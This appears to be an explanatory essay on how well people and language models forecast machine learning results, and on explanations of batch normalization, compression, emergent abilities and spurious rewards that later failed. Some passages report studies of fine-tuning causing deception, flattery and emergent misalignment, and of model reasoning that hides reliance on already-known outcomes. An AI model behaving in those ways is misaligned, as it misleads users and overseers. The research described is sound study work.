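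Running the same experiment twice can give different scores, because training usually starts from random numbers and shuffles the data. A seed is a number that fixes these random choices, and nobody can predict how a new one will affect the score. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) estimated how much of the forecasting error comes from seeds. They asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from four research tasks, given a description of each experiment and the results of earlier ones in the same project. They measured errors relative to the typical change in score from one experiment to the next.

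| Forecast | Average error |
|---|---|
| Repeat the project's last score | 0.608 |
| Repeat its best score so far | 0.561 |
| Best language models | about 0.41 |
| Know each experiment's true average score | 0.211 |

Jaffe and Sherburn estimated the last figure, the minimum error, by repeating 24 experiments nine times each with new seeds. The best models had closed about half the gap between the error from predicting the previous score again and this minimum. The true minimum is probably higher, because the repeats varied only the seeds, and the AI agent that wrote the code could have turned the same description into slightly different programs.

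Some surprising results are therefore due only to luck, but people will still come up with other explanations for them. In *TasteVal*'s main experiment, where people and models planned research projects, the strongest human researchers began by measuring how much scores varied between identical runs. They later ignored any improvement from a single run that was smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a new seed.

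Prediction gets easier once training has started. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, showed language models the first 20% of each of 682 training runs, along with the settings and code, and asked them to predict the rest of each curve. Their skill score is 0 for repeating the last value and 1 for a perfect forecast. On training loss curves, the best language model scored 0.66, and a program that extended the curve without any information about the experiment scored 0.62. In reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good outputs, the curves are noisier, and the best scores were 0.43 for a language model and 0.13 for a curve-extending program.

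Failures were the hardest to predict. Zhao and colleagues allowed each warning system one false alarm for every five healthy runs. At that rate, only one system caught at least half of the failing runs in advance, and it monitored the same measurement the researchers had used to define many of the failures. The systems were good at predicting that a smooth curve would stay smooth, but surprising results are more often breaks in the pattern.

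Models did better at predicting the effect of a change that someone had described to them. Zhao and colleagues trained a small language model with and without a code change that took effect only after the visible part of the run. Two leading models picked the better run in all 36 pairs. However, every pair tested the same change, which froze one part of the network early in training, so the result is closer to one correct prediction than to 36 independent ones.

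### Experience helps more than reasoning

*Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested what improves forecasts, using 2,653 experiments from nine research settings. It measured rank correlation, which is 1 if the predicted order of the results matches the real one and 0 if the two are unrelated. Claude Opus 5 averaged 0.51 from general knowledge alone and 0.77 after reading records of earlier experiments in the same setting. In a comparison of 13 models in one setting, the weakest model with records (0.64) beat the strongest without them (0.62). Raising reasoning effort from its lowest level to its highest increased the correlation only from 0.61 to 0.65.

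Records from other settings also helped, but less, raising the average from 0.63 to 0.73. They can also lead to wrong predictions. A variant of Muon, a training algorithm, had improved results in most of the other settings, so a simple method that copies the outcomes of similar experiments predicted an improvement in a new setting. But the new setting already used Muon, and the variant made its results worse.

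If the same is true of people, someone who has run a hundred similar experiments has a much better claim to have foreseen a result than someone who reasons from general principles. The first person can also cite those experiments as evidence.

Small models can also learn from past results. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) trained a model with 8 billion parameters on pairs of ideas from public leaderboards. It got 77.1% of pairs right, against 61.1% for OpenAI's much larger GPT-5. The researchers used the same strict two-order scoring as Wen and colleagues, so random guessing would give 25%, but they left out pairs with nearly equal scores, which made the questions easier. On a newer set of leaderboards outside language processing, the best trained models got only 46% to 49% right, and GPT-5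 got 46%. These scores are still well above guessing, but much of the skill didn't carry over to unfamiliar subjects.

Both teams also tried training models on explanations. Wen and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write several explanations for each training pair, discarded those that picked the wrong winner, and trained the model on the rest. Its accuracy was 48%, compared with 77% when it learned only which idea had won. Mule and colleagues did much the same using explanations written by GPT-5, and their small model scored 25.5%, although it was trained on far fewer pairs than the version that learned only the winners. A hindsight rationalization only has to lead to the known result. Every explanation in the training data did that, but it was evidently not enough to make the explanations useful for predicting new results.

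One reason may be that the explanations were poor, which Wen and colleagues suspect because GPT-4.1's accuracy was close to chance when it wrote them. Mule and colleagues raised accuracy to about 70% by following the training on explanations with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct predictions. Even so, one of the resulting models gave reasons such as an idea being "more recent" when the descriptions contained no dates.

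### When a model already knows the answer

A language model's training data may include reports of an experiment. The model can then recall the result instead of forecasting it, a problem researchers call leakage, and its score will be too high to reflect its forecasting ability.

Telling the model to ignore what it knows doesn't solve the problem. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 477 questions from forecasting competitions and told them to use only information from before 2023. The instruction removed only 48% of the models' advantage on events that happened before their training data ended. Fischhoff's students also had difficulty ignoring the outcomes they had read.

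The earlier questions might have been easier, so the team also compared two models on questions about the last three months of 2024. A DeepSeek model whose training data covered that period had a Brier score of 0.136, while GPT-5.1, whose data ended in September, scored 0.204. On questions about events after both models' training data ended, GPT-5.1 was slightly better.

Reading a model's reasoning doesn't reliably expose leakage, where a forecast depends partly on already knowing the outcome. About 98% of the written reasoning didn't refer to later events, yet the forecasts still benefited from knowing them. Models trained specifically to reason gave the cleanest explanations but had the largest remaining advantage from this knowledge.

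*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes less obvious forms of leakage. A search engine restricted to pages from before 2020 still links "jan 6" with American politics, because its ranking reflects the 2021 attack on the Capitol. The stated end date of a model's training data is also unreliable. One version of GPT-4o responded that it had no information about a November 2023 meeting until the researchers told it that its training data extended to that month. The choice of questions can also reveal answers. For example, if the answer to "Will people discover alien life before 2040?" is already known in 2035, it must be yes.

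To limit leakage, Wen and colleagues required at least one idea in each pair to have appeared after GPT-4.1's stated cutoff, and their search tool returned only earlier papers. Stated cutoffs are unreliable, so the 33 unpublished pairs are a safer test. Accuracy was lower on those pairs, which could be due to leakage in the main test, the unfamiliarity of the unpublished ideas, or chance. Mule and colleagues used public leaderboards, so GPT-5 may have seen some of the answers.

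Bansal and colleagues ran new experiments, so no model could have had access to the results, but people had discussed these competitions online for years. Jaffe and Sherburn wrote new tasks and keep them secret. Wang and colleagues also ran their own experiments, and when they supplied records from other settings, they removed near-copies of the test experiments.

Zhao and colleagues measured how much difference such precautions make. Researchers often train a group of models that differ only in a few settings, such as size or learning rate. A conventional prediction program scored 0.79 when its training data included other runs from the same group, and 0.28 when it did not. The higher score is a fair estimate of how well the program would work for someone who has already trained half of the models in a group, but it is misleading as an estimate of how well anyone can predict a new line of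 research.

### Predicting a new kind of behaviour

In all of these studies, forecasters were told what to predict, usually a score. Emergent misalignment was a different kind of surprise, because few people would have thought to ask whether a model trained on insecure code would praise Nazis.

Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) came closer to this problem in *Alignment Forecasting*. They fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets and used multiple-choice questions to measure 16 kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery. Forecasters predicted how likely a given dataset was to make a given model noticeably worse in a given way. The main measure is how often a forecaster gave a higher probability to a case in which the behaviour appeared than to one in which it did not. Guessing would score 50%, and leading language models scored between 48% and 65%.

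A system trained on earlier results reached 80%, even when tested on new datasets and on stronger models than it had learned from. Its Brier score was 0.134. The behaviour appeared in about 22% of the test cases, so a forecaster who always said 22% would have scored about 0.17. The system relied mostly on one signal, how strongly a dataset encouraged bad behaviour of *any* kind. Chen and colleagues chose this signal because research on emergent misalignment had shown that narrow training can have broad effects. They would have had much less reason to include it before that discovery.

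The system also needs someone to name the behaviour first. Chen and colleagues leave unknown kinds of failure to future work and suggest hiding some of the 16 behaviours during training to see whether the system still flags the datasets that cause them. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) proposes another way to predict unintended behaviour before training. It focuses on harmless-looking data that passes on hidden traits, which is again an effect researchers had already discovered.

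There is far less data on new kinds of behaviour than on comparisons between methods, because conference papers contain thousands of comparisons, while each new kind of behaviour can only be discovered once. Nobody knows how often researchers foresee a new kind of behaviour, and neither the 48.9% nor the 82% measures this. The survey before the emergent misalignment paper is one of the few relevant records, but it gave researchers a list of outcomes to rate, so they didn't have to think of the outcomes themselves, which may be the hardest part.

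## Which confident explanations of machine learning results later failed?

Later tests cast doubt on several explanations that machine learning researchers had repeated as fact. Four well-known cases concern a method for speeding up training, networks' ability to generalize, sudden jumps in language models' abilities, and the finding that random rewards can improve a model's mathematics scores.

People remember these cases because the explanations failed, so the cases can't show how often explanations fail. Estimating that rate would require a sample chosen without regard to whether the explanations held up, such as every explanation offered at one conference in one year.

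| Result | Explanation | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|
| Batch normalization speeds up training | It keeps the inputs to each layer stable | Refuted as the main cause |
| Batch normalization speeds up training | It makes the loss surface smoother | Narrowed, mainly to deep networks |
| Trained networks work on new data | They compress their inputs late in training | Refuted as a general rule; weaker versions disputed |
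| Language models gain some abilities suddenly as they grow | Scale unlocks new abilities abruptly | Narrowed; disputed for some tasks |
| Random rewards improve mathematics scores | Training brings out skills the model already had | Narrowed to certain models; cause disputed |

### Batch normalization and internal covariate shift

A neural network consists of layers, each of which takes a list of numbers, combines them using adjustable weights, and passes the results, called activations, to the next layer. Training repeatedly changes the weights by a small step in the direction that reduces the loss, and the learning rate controls the size of the steps. In the early 2010s, networks with many layers were slow to train because larger steps tended to make the loss grow uncontrollably.

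Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, introduced an operation that greatly reduced this problem. Networks learn from small groups of examples called mini-batches. Batch normalization takes one activation, looks at its values x₁, x₂ and so on across the mini-batch, and replaces each value as follows:

BN(xᵢ) = γ × (xᵢ − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + β

Here μ is the average of the values, σ² is their variance, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The network learns the scale γ and the shift β along with its weights, so it can restore the original values if that helps. *Normalization Layers*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, gives the example of the values 2, 4, 6 and 8. Their average and variance are both 5, so before scaling and shifting they become about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. The values 20, 40, 60 and 80 become the same four numbers.

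Ioffe and Szegedy attributed the benefit to reducing internal covariate shift, their term for the change in the distribution of a network's activations as its weights change. Suppose a layer has learned to treat an input near 3 as a sign of a cat. If an update to the earlier layers moves that input to 5, the layer has to adjust before it can learn anything new. In their account, batch normalization fixes the mean and variance of every layer's inputs, so the layers don't have to keep readjusting.

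The explanation was convincing partly because batch normalization worked so well. With it, a leading image classifier reached the same accuracy in 14 times fewer training steps. The explanation also extended something researchers had known for decades, that networks train faster when their original inputs have a mean of zero and equal variances. The direct evidence for the mechanism was much weaker. Ioffe and Szegedy plotted the inputs to one typical unit in a small digit-recognition network and found that they were steadier with batch normalization. This showed that the method could stabilize inputs, but not that the stability made training faster.

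Batch normalization's inventors began with the idea of internal covariate shift, designed a method to reduce it, and found that the method sped up training. Their explanation was therefore not a hindsight rationalization. But other explanations of what batch normalization does also implied faster training, so the result gave little reason to prefer theirs.

Later researchers repeated the explanation with more confidence than the evidence allowed. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) quoted a paper that called it "well-known" that internal covariate shift makes deep networks hard to optimize. They complained that the 2015 paper gave no way to measure the change in a distribution, which left the claim too vague to be true or false. The name was also misleading, because in statistics a covariate shift is a change in the inputs that leaves the relation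 between inputs and correct labels the same. Lipton and Steinhardt admitted to presenting speculation as explanation in their own papers.

### Putting the instability back

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues tested the explanation in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (2018) by adding instability to a normalized network. They trained three versions of an image classifier: one plain, one with batch normalization, and one with batch normalization followed by random noise. The noise shifted and stretched the activations by different amounts at every training step, so the inputs to each layer kept changing.

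The noisy network trained almost as well as the one with ordinary batch normalization, and much better than the plain network, although its activations were less stable than the plain network's. If stable inputs were the reason for the speed-up, the noise should have removed most of it.

When Santurkar and colleagues added the same noise to the plain network, it failed to train at all, so instability can do serious harm. In the noisy network with batch normalization, the next normalization layer corrected the mean and variance again before the disturbance could build up. One could defend the original account by saying that batch normalization protects a network from shifts instead of preventing them. But that is a different explanation from the one in the 2015 paper, and it doesn't show that a plain network suffers from harmful shifts when no noise is added.

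A second experiment measured this directly. A layer's gradient says how the loss would change with each of its weights, and training uses it to decide the next step. Santurkar and colleagues calculated each layer's gradient, G, then updated only the earlier layers and calculated it again, G′:

internal covariate shift = ‖G − G′‖

The bars mean the length of the difference between the two gradients. A large difference means that updating the earlier layers has changed how this layer should be updated. Networks with batch normalization had about as much of this shift as networks without it, and often more. The contrast was greatest in a 25-layer network made only of linear operations, where the gradients hardly changed after the update without batch normalization but were almost uncorrelated before and after with it. The network still reached a much lower loss with batch normalization.

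Santurkar and colleagues also plotted the activations in an ordinary network and found that their stability differed only slightly with and without batch normalization. This finding addresses a fair objection to the second experiment, which is that Ioffe and Szegedy were talking about distributions of activations, not gradients.

*Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, mildly defends the 2015 paper. The researcher Ali Rahimi had used internal covariate shift as a main example in a 2017 speech comparing deep learning to alchemy. The textbook argues that the idea deserves no more criticism than thousands of similarly vague claims published every year, but concludes that reducing internal covariate shift does not seem to be a valid explanation.

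### Has the smoother-loss explanation held up?

Santurkar and colleagues argued instead that batch normalization allows larger training steps by smoothing the loss landscape, where each position is a setting of the network's weights and the height is the loss. On a rough landscape, the slope can change sharply within a short distance, so only small steps are safe. Early in training, moving along the gradient changed the gradient far less in the normalized network than in the plain one, by a factor of close to 100.

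Santurkar and colleagues also tried other ways of rescaling activations. These methods made the distributions of layer inputs shift more than in a plain network, but they smoothed the loss landscape and improved training about as much as batch normalization. This was good evidence against the internal covariate shift explanation, and it fitted the new one. They also proved that, under certain conditions, adding batch normalization after a layer limits how steeply the loss can change.

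The new explanation soon needed qualifying. In *PyHessian*, Yao, Gholami and colleagues (2019) pointed out that the proof considers one layer at a time and ignores how the layers interact. They measured the curvature of the whole landscape (how quickly its slope changes) in image classifiers with different numbers of layers.

| Layers | Accuracy with batch normalization | Accuracy without it | Effect of removing it on curvature |
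|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 92.01% | 87.27% | Lower |
| 32 | 92.05% | 66.57% | Much higher |
| 38 | 92.37% | 53.65% | Much higher |
| 56 | 93.59% | Training failed | |

Removing batch normalization from the 20-layer network made its landscape flatter, but accuracy still fell by almost five percentage points, so a smoother landscape can hardly be the reason that batch normalization helps this network. For the deeper networks, the results agree with Santurkar and colleagues. Both sets of measurements can be right, because one team looked mainly along the direction of the next step and the other looked at curvature overall.

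Smoothness alone also doesn't determine how fast a network trains. *An Investigation into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue Density* (2019) describes two almost identical networks that calculated batch normalization statistics differently. Their maximum curvature was nearly the same, but one trained far faster.

Other work supports a limited version of the explanation. *Is Batch Norm unique?* (2020) found that most normalization methods remove the directions of unusually high curvature, so the effect is real but not specific to batch normalization. *The Hidden Power of Normalization Layers in Neural Networks* (2025) proved that normalization can reduce the sharpness of the loss by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of normalization layers. This would explain why Yao and colleagues saw smoothing only in deeper networks. But the proof concerns the sharpest points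 of the loss landscape, and training may never get close to them.

In their 2018 theory, Santurkar and colleagues stated a false lemma, or minor theorem, that normalization brings a network's best weights closer to its starting weights. Dannemann and Junike (2025), in *Batch normalization does not improve initialization*, found a counterexample with one artificial neuron and three data points. They started the neuron at (1, 3), its best weights without normalization. The lemma implies that these weights are also best with normalization, but the loss still slopes there. Normalization subtracts the average, which acts as a constant term that the plain neuron lacks, so the best weights with normalization lie in the direction (5, 3).

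The error had stood for more than six years, and a later book had repeated the lemma. But the counterexample shows only that batch normalization doesn't *always* give a better start, so the paper's title overstates the result. *On the Geometry of Deep Learning* (2024) argues that batch normalization does help at the start of training, because it moves the boundaries between the regions into which a network divides its inputs closer to the training data.

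### Larger steps and the control of scale

In *Understanding Batch Normalization*, Bjorck, Gomes and colleagues (2018) asked whether batch normalization's benefit came from the normalization itself or from the higher learning rates it allows. Their 110-layer image classifier could use a learning rate of 0.1 with batch normalization. Without it, they had to reduce the rate to 0.0001, and training took about 2,400 passes through the data instead of 165. When they trained the normalized network at 0.0001, it was no more accurate than the network without normalization.

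They traced the difference to activations that grow from layer to layer. In a plain network, one large step can make the activations in the last layers explode, while batch normalization resets their scale at every layer. Normalizing only the last layer allowed a learning rate of 0.03 and gave about two-thirds of the full improvement in accuracy. This is hard to reconcile with the internal covariate shift explanation, because the inputs to the intermediate layers were still free to drift.

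The method's history fits this fairly well. *BatchNorm ten years on* (2025), a blog post about a talk by Ioffe, reports that batch normalization cut the training time of Google's image classifier from 30 days to 15, and that raising the learning rate then cut it to three. The higher rate thus gave the larger speed-up, a factor of five, though the initial factor of two was already considerable.

The current edition of *Dive into Deep Learning* also emphasizes scale. Doubling all the weights that feed into a normalized activation doubles its values, and normalization removes the doubling. The loss therefore depends on the direction of the weight vector but not on its length. Overly large steps partly correct themselves because a step is always at right angles to the current weight vector, so it makes the vector longer, and longer vectors have proportionally smaller gradients. If the vector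 has length 5 and a step has length 12, the new length is 13, and later gradients are about 5/13 of what they would otherwise have been.

Dive into Deep Learning tests batch normalization on a small image classifier. The classifier trains well at any peak learning rate from 0.03 to 10 with batch normalization, but only at about 1 to 3 without it. The chapter also cites networks from 2021 that reached top accuracy without normalization layers by controlling the scale of their weights. It says there is still no full theoretical explanation of why batch normalization helps deep networks.

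The larger-step, smoothness and scale explanations are largely compatible, since each explains why big steps become safe. The claim that stable input distributions are responsible failed. ICML, which had published the original paper, gave it a Test of Time award in July 2025. The award talk, *Batch Normalization* (2025), had the subtitle "the right, the wrong, and the unexpected".

The old explanation is still in circulation. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) teaches that batch normalization resolves internal covariate shift. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) calls internal covariate shift and smoothing complementary views, and adds that smoothing is easier to test. Kainz, in lecture notes for Imperial College London, tells students that the original motivation was wrong, but also that such doubts are always easy to raise with hindsight.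 Few people seem to have raised them in print in 2015, and it took three years for someone to test the explanation by adding the noise back.

### Do networks generalize by compressing information?

Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Naftali Tishby tried to explain in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (2017) why large networks usually work on new data even though they can memorize their training data. They studied a small network that learned to classify patterns of twelve binary digits as yes or no, and measured how much information each layer kept about the network's input.

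The usual measure is mutual information. For an input X and a layer's activations T:

I(X; T) = H(T) − H(T | X)

H(T) is the entropy of the activations, which measures in bits how uncertain their values are. H(T | X) is the uncertainty that remains once the input is known. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby found that the network first gained information about the correct answers, then spent a much longer phase losing information about the inputs. They attributed this compression to the randomness of training on small batches, and argued that compression makes networks generalize by discarding irrelevant details.

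The idea built on an established theory, and the two phases were clearly visible in the plots. If correct, it would also explain deep learning in general with a single principle. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, watched Tishby's talk in Berlin and emailed him that the idea might be the answer to a really major puzzle. *Quanta Magazine* quoted the email in 2017.

Andrew Saxe and colleagues tested the claim in *On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2018). The original network used the tanh function, which limits every activation to between −1 and 1. Networks that used the more common ReLU function, which sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, usually showed no compression phase but still generalized. Some networks that compressed generalized badly. The compression phase also appeared when training used all the data at every step, so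 the randomness of small batches could not be its cause.

Saxe and colleagues also explained where the compression came from. A network without added noise always gives the same activations for the same input, so H(T | X) is zero and the measured information equals the entropy of the activations. Researchers calculate that entropy by sorting the activations into bins.

Suppose a tanh unit receives four equally likely inputs, and its activations are sorted into four bins of width 0.5. Early in training, the activations are −0.7, −0.2, 0.2 and 0.7. Each falls into its own bin, which gives 2 bits of information. When the weights triple, the activations move to about −0.99, −0.54, 0.54 and 0.99. Two fall into the lowest bin and two into the highest, so the measurement drops to 1 bit. But the four values are still different, so the next layer could tell the inputs apart.

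Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby disputed this on the public review page of the paper by Saxe and colleagues, arguing that the critics had estimated information badly and that ReLU networks do compress when it is estimated better. Later work partly supported them. In *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019), Ivan Chelombiev and colleagues adjusted the bins to the range of the activations and found compression in some networks without tanh, but the amount varied and compression did not always occur.

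In *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2019), Ziv Goldfeld and colleagues added a little noise inside the network to make mutual information well defined. They found that mutual information fell when examples of the same class gathered into clusters. The bins in the earlier studies had roughly measured this clustering, so the 2017 plots showed a real effect, though not quite the loss of information that Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had described.

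The general claim that networks generalize because of a separate compression phase caused by random training steps has been refuted. Whether compression and generalization are linked in a weaker way is still an open question. Kenji Kawaguchi and colleagues proved in *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?* (2023) that keeping less information about the input can guarantee a smaller gap between performance on training data and on new data. That guarantee doesn't imply that ordinary networks generalize because of compression.

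### Do language models gain abilities suddenly?

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models' scores would not have predicted it. For example, versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with fewer than about 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) scored close to zero on three-digit addition and subtraction, but scores rose sharply from that size.

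Current models have no trouble with such sums, but the pattern in these older models mattered because it suggested that increasing scale could produce new and possibly dangerous abilities without warning. The jumps also resembled water's abrupt change into ice, and many readers took them as evidence of a similar change inside the models. But Wei and colleagues did not claim to know the cause, and they noted that a strict scoring rule might hide gradual progress.

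Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues made that possibility the main explanation in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). If a sum has a ten-digit answer and a model gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰. Suppose accuracy per digit rises steadily across five models, each ten times larger than the one before.

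| Model | Chance of getting each digit right | Average number of correct digits | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| B | 60% | 6 | 0.6% |
| C | 70% | 7 | 2.8% |
| D | 80% | 8 | 10.7% |
| E | 90% | 9 | 34.9% |

The average number of correct digits increases by one from each model to the next, but the score for whole answers seems to jump between models C and E. A small test exaggerates the effect. On 100 questions, model A would most likely score zero, and model B would score zero slightly more than half the time.

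Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they gave credit for nearly correct answers, the jump became a smooth improvement. When they kept the strict score but used more questions, the smaller models did better than chance. They also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on a large collection of tasks appeared under two scoring rules. One required the whole answer to match, and the other counted an answer as correct only if the model ranked the correct option first. They also produced apparent jumps in image-processing networks by choosing a suitably strict measure, which is strong evidence because nobody had reported emergent abilities there.

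Wei replied in a 2023 blog post that for many tasks the strict score is the one that matters. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38 and has little use for partial credit. This doesn't conflict with the calculation in the table, since a jump in useful answers can matter even if the underlying progress is gradual. But it does limit what the calculation shows, because finding a smoother measure after the jump is not the same as using it to forecast the jump.

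Later studies found sudden jumps in performance that remain when the scoring rule is changed. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues, in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), compared models by their loss on general text. On some tasks, performance stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell below a threshold, even under smooth scoring rules. Rosie Zhao, Naomi Saphra and colleagues offered another explanation in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025). They trained models that differed only in their random seeds and found that on some tasks the models either succeeded or failed, with little in between. Larger models succeeded more often, so the chance of success could rise gradually with size while any single series of increasingly large models showed a jump.

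Schaeffer and colleagues claimed that many reported emergent abilities came from the choice of measure, not that emergent abilities are impossible. Their claim has held up well, unlike the broader claim that all sudden gains are illusions. The original belief that scale itself unlocks abilities abruptly now applies at most to a smaller set of tasks, and researchers still disagree about why those tasks behave as they do.

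### Why did random rewards improve mathematics scores?

In 2025 Rulin Shao and colleagues reported in *Spurious Rewards* that a model could improve at mathematics even when its training rewards did not favor correct answers. In the usual method, a model writes several answers to each problem, a program rewards each one with 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and training makes the rewarded answers more likely. Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model from Alibaba, and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Rewarding correct answers raised its score by 29.1 percentage points, rewarding wrong answers raised it by 24.1, and giving random rewards raised it by 21.4.

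The same training did little for models from other developers, such as Meta's Llama, so Shao and colleagues looked for something special about Qwen. They found that it often wrote Python code to solve problems, although it couldn't run the code, and that these answers were more accurate than its others. After training, even with random rewards, it wrote code in more than 90% of answers, up from 65%. They concluded that training had brought out a useful habit the model already had.

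It was still unclear how random rewards could encourage any habit, because random pushes up and down should cancel out. Shao and colleagues suggested that the cause was a limit in the training method, which stops rewarding an increase in a word's probability once that probability has risen by about 20% in one round. A word with a probability of 5% reaches the limit at 6%, but a word at 90% would reach it only at 108%, which is impossible, so the limit never holds that word back. Random rewards could thus favour whatever the model already tended to write. When Shao and colleagues removed the limit, the reliable gains from random rewards disappeared.

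The explanation was persuasive because it covered both the gains and the difference between models, and it had passed a test. But in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suspected a simpler cause. The MATH-500 problems and their solutions had been online for years, so Qwen might have seen them during training, and meaningless rewards could then help it recall the answers.

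Wu and colleagues gave the models only the first 60% of each problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the problems word for word and answered 53.6% correctly. Llama 3.1 8B completed 3.8% and answered 2.4% correctly. On LiveMathBench, a newer set of problems, Qwen completed none word for word and answered only 2% correctly. The difference between the old and new problems is hard to explain except by memorization.

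Wu and colleagues then created arithmetic problems from random numbers, which no model could have seen before. If random rewards had worked because Qwen was strong at mathematics, they should have worked on these problems too. Correct rewards steadily improved the model, but random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain. Rewarding only wrong answers quickly made the model worse. They concluded that the original result came mainly from memorized test problems.

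The evidence of memorization is very strong, but it is less certain that memorization explains the gains. Long random calculations differ from competition problems in other ways besides being new. For example, they leave less room for clever methods, so a habit that helps on MATH-500 might be useless on them. A better control would use new competition problems similar to those in MATH-500.

Wu and colleagues also found that part of the gain had little to do with either explanation. Researchers usually give Qwen its questions in a fixed chatbot format, which considerably lowers the untrained model's score. Much of the apparent improvement only restored the score the model could already reach without the format. Measured from that score, which is the correct baseline, random rewards still produced some gain, but it was smaller than it had first appeared.

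Later studies have supported parts of both accounts. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found signs of memorization in the internal activity of the trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and the newer Qwen3-8B, but not in Llama or OLMo, another open model. The study also found a slight improvement on LiveMathBench, where memory can't have helped much, and attributed it to skills the model already had, such as setting out a solution in a standard way. This explanation is close to the original one, but it accounts for a much smaller effect.

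*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) defends an explanation based on the training method. It argues that the limit on changes in probability mainly alters how varied a model's answers are, and doesn't teach the model anything from the rewards. It also argues that its training problems don't overlap with Qwen's earlier training data. But this doesn't answer Wu and colleagues, who were concerned about the test problems, and the paper accepts that researchers have found contamination in tests such as MATH-500.

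The contamination explanation also has a gap. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* names Minerva Math as one of the two tests on which meaningless rewards changed scores most. Yet when Wu and colleagues showed Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each of Minerva's 272 problems, it completed only one problem word for word. The model may remember the problems in a form that this check doesn't detect, or the rewards may have improved its score for another reason.

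## When does an explanation given after the result deserve belief?

Several of those failed explanations fitted the original results well, so an explanation needs more than a good fit to be credible. Philosophers have argued since the 1840s about what else it needs. *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?* (Pizzochero and Ratti, 2026) uses the philosopher White's definitions, under which a theory *accommodates* a result if someone built the theory to fit it, and *predicts* the result otherwise. A theory can therefore predict a result that people have known for decades. An older definition counted only results still unknown when the theory appeared as predictions.

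Predictivism is the view that a result supports a theory more strongly if the theory predicted it. William Whewell argued that a theory can't correctly predict a surprising result by chance. John Stuart Mill replied that such successes impress "the ignorant vulgar" but should carry little weight with scientists (*Prediction versus Accommodation*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018).

### Mercury's orbit

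Mercury's closest point to the sun shifts slightly with each orbit. More than half a century before Einstein explained it, Urbain Le Verrier discovered that this point moves faster than Newton's theory implies. The discrepancy is 43 arcseconds per century (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). *Einstein and the Perihelion Motion of Mercury* (Janssen and Renn, 2021) describes how Einstein and Michele Besso calculated in 1913 that a draft of Einstein's new theory of gravity accounted for only 18 of the 43. In November 1915 the finished theory, general relativity, accounted for all of them.

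Einstein had no adjustable parameter that could raise the prediction from 18 to 43 arcseconds. *Einstein and the problem of confirmation by previously known evidence* (Weinstein, 2022) gives the two formulas, which both multiply a fixed number by the same quantity, one that depends on the sun's mass and the size and shape of Mercury's orbit. The fixed number is 1.25π in the draft theory and 3π in general relativity, which is 2.4 times as large. If astronomers had first measured the discrepancy in 1916, general relativity would have implied the same 43 arcseconds and matched the measurement equally well. The argument for ignoring timing is that the logical relation between theory and evidence is the same in either order.

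Einstein did know the target, though, and had hoped since 1907 to explain Mercury's motion. The match would be less impressive if he had tried one theory after another until one gave 43. But Weinstein argues that Einstein abandoned the draft mainly because he found an error in its treatment of rotation, which he connected with the wrong value for Mercury. He also required the new equations to hold in every coordinate system, and Pizzochero and Ratti point out that such principles do not come from the data. The discrepancy was part of why he decided the draft was wrong, but he did not use 43 to build its replacement.

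Known evidence also creates a puzzle for Bayes' theorem. If everyone already knows a result E, its probability is 1, with or without the new theory T:

P(T | E) = P(T) × P(E | T) / P(E) = P(T) × 1 / 1 = P(T)

The philosopher Clark Glymour pointed out the absurd consequence that old evidence can never support a new theory. Bas van Fraassen replied that physicists did learn in 1915 that general relativity accounts for Mercury's motion. Colin Howson proposed using the probabilities people would have assigned if they had not known the result.

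Howson's solution requires people to set aside what they know, which Fischhoff's students did badly. Kerr raised the same objection. Rubin replies in *The Costs of HARKing* that scientists have to justify their starting probabilities in public, for example with a survey of expert opinion. METR's trial had such a survey, so anyone who now says that a slowdown was likely from the start has to explain why the experts forecast a speedup.

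### What the timing can reveal

A weaker and much less controversial form of predictivism holds that proposing a hypothesis before the result does not itself support the hypothesis, but is often a sign of something that does. John Maynard Keynes argued in 1921 that prediction seems so persuasive because people who propose a hypothesis before seeing the data usually have some other reason for it, whereas a hypothesis made to fit the data may have no other support. He thought that a hypothesis that was only a guess gains nothing from having come first.

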